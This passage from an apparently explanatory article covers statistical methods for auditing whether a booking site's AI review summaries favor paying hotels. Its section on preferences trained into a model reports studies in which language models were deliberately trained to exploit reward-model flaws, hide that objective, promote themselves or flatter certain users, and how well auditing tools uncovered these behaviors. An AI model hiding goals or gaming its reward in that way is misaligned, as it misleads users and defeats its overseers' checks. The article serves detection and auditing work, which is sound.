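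The choice of outcome also matters. If Drexler and Polacek had relied on interest rates alone, they would have overstated the rating inflation, because part of the extra interest compensated insurers for holding bonds that were hard to sell. Refunds have a similar weakness, because some hotels have more generous refund policies, and complaints depend on which guests bother to complain. For restaurants, health inspections would be a better outcome, since neither the site nor its clients decide the result.

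The bands should be narrow. If one band includes every summary that scores between 6 and 8, and most clients score near 6, more trouble at client hotels may only reflect their lower scores. The test also can't distinguish favoritism by the site from manipulation by the hotel.

### Comparison with a reference summarizer

An auditor without access to the site's system can give the public reviews to an independent summarizer and compare the results:

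estimate = average (site − reference) for clients − average (site − reference) for non-clients.

Suppose clients' summaries score 7.4 on the site and 6.9 from the reference, while non-clients' score 6.6 and 6.4. The site's summaries are more favorable than the reference's by 0.5 points for clients and 0.2 points for non-clients. The 0.2 points are a difference in general positivity, so subtracting them leaves an estimated favoritism of 0.3 points. Finke and Casper used the same kind of comparison for AI companies' models.

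The reference can be biased as long as it treats clients and non-clients alike. If it favors famous chains, and famous chains are more likely to pay, the comparison will understate the site's favoritism. Using models from several developers and masking the hotels' names would reduce this risk. The two systems may also differ in how they treat good and bad hotels for reasons unrelated to payment, so the auditor needs to compare hotels with similar reviews.

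### What each level of access adds

| Access | What the auditor can do | What may remain hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public pages | Compare published summaries, follow them over time and use a reference summarizer | Exact payments, removed reviews and rejected drafts |
| Test accounts | See how summaries vary between travelers, and what changes when a chosen business pays | The cause of any difference |
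| Instructions and change logs | Find out what payment data the model receives, and who changed the system and when | Preferences that the model learned in training |
| The model itself | Run identity swaps in any number and examine the model's inner workings | Steps outside the model, such as removing reviews |

Public pages often don't show exactly who pays. If an outsider misclassifies 20% of the hotels in each group, a true difference of 60% versus 55% shrinks to 59% versus 56%. Detecting it then takes about 4,260 summaries per group instead of 1,530.

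A consumer organization could set up test accounts by recruiting 200 restaurants and paying for subscriptions for a random half of them. Because the subscribers would be chosen at random, better restaurants wouldn't be more likely to subscribe. But with 100 restaurants in each group, the test would have 80% power only for differences of about 20 percentage points or more, so it could detect blatant favoritism but would probably miss a 5-point difference.

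Reading the instructions and logs can settle some questions without statistics. An instruction to write upbeat summaries of partner hotels, for example, is direct evidence of favoritism. The logs also provide exact dates for before-and-after comparisons and show which steps an identity swap has to include. But reading these records can't rule out favoritism that nobody wrote down.

### Preferences trained into a model

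To study how to find an unwritten preference in a model, researchers have deliberately trained one into it and asked others to discover it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in *reward models*, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, and to conceal that it did so. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of the four teams that investigated the model without knowing its objective identified that objective.

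Sheshadri and colleagues extended the idea to 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behavior. Two of these behaviors are close to client favoritism. Some models summarized information in ways that promoted themselves, and others gave only positive feedback to Anthropic employees. An AI investigator talked to each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. It succeeded if any guess was right.

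With ordinary chat, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second language model to write many different openings, which the model under investigation then continued. On the models hardest to audit, the average success rate across all tools was only 22.2%.

On the easiest group of models, tools that read or altered internal activity raised the success rate only from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with stronger training against confessing, they lowered it slightly. None of these tools helped to find the favoritism toward Anthropic employees. A different method, making the models write the user's next message, found it in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on some models. The models invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the investigator knew what to test.

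Some of the planted behaviors may have been too weak to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that only 7 of 13 AuditBench models passed a check of whether they showed their planted behavior. To pass, a model had to show it in more than half of its responses to suitable prompts, and at least 20 percentage points more often than an ordinary model. Sheshadri and colleagues' main results come from models built on a different system, so this doesn't directly explain their failures. But a summarizer that drops 5% more complaints for clients would fail the same check and still affect thousands of hotels.

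Other methods look for traces of the training itself. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares a model's word probabilities before and after training and lists the words that became more likely. It recovered several of the false beliefs that Marks and colleagues had planted, including one that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate. The choice of text mattered, since a planted belief about Spanish answers appeared when the test used Spanish or multilingual text. An auditor of a booking site should therefore use hotel reviews. The auditor would also need the version of the model from before the site trained it.

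*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes a search for planted behaviors, including promotion of a fictional dessert brand, Lunaria Mousse. The method found internal patterns that were at least five times as active in answers showing a planted behavior as in ordinary answers. Suppressing these patterns eliminated the behavior, which is good evidence that they caused it. But the models had shown the planted behavior every time on the relevant prompts, and slight favoritism might produce a much weaker internal signal.

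These studies also differ in what they count as success. In *Distill to Detect* (2026), an investigator looking for a planted preference for Fanta had to name it exactly. AuditBench is more lenient because it allows ten guesses. An auditor of a booking site has an easier task in one respect, because the suspected cause is already known. I would therefore start with identity swaps, using both payment data and hotel names, and examine the model's inner workings mainly to explain any difference the swaps found.

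### False alarms

If better hotels are more likely to pay, a regression can show favoritism even when the site is honest. The auditor can check for this by looking at hotels that started paying in, say, June. If their summaries from March, before they had paid anything, were already warmer than those of similar hotels that never paid, the regression probably hasn't accounted for their better reviews. The site might also have been flattering hotels it hoped to recruit, so the auditor would need to run an identity swap before anyone accused the site.

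Running many tests makes a false positive more likely. An auditor who checks five kinds of complaint in four cities runs 20 tests. If the tests are independent and the site favors nobody, the chance of at least one result significant at the 5% level is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). Testing once a month for a year gives a 46% chance. Reporting only the significant result would make a fair site look biased.

The auditor should choose the main measure before seeing the data and publish every result. Standard corrections can limit false alarms from the remaining tests. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies two such corrections to every comparison a user runs, including any the user might prefer not to report. Holm's method limits the chance of any false alarm, while the Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings.

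Correcting for multiple tests makes real favoritism harder to find. The simplest correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, which gives 0.25% for 20 tests. Distinguishing 60% coverage from 55% then takes about 2,910 summaries per group instead of 1,530.

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that the site is unbiased. With 1,530 summaries per group, the margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points. If the auditor finds that summaries of clients omit complaints 1 point more often, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 2.5 points less often to 4.5 points more often. The published report should give that range.

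Before accusing a site, the auditor can repeat the test on new hotels. An honest site would show a significant difference in favor of clients in both tests in only about 1 of 1,600 audits. But a site that really favors clients by 5 points would show a significant difference in both tests only 64% of the time, unless the auditor used larger tests.
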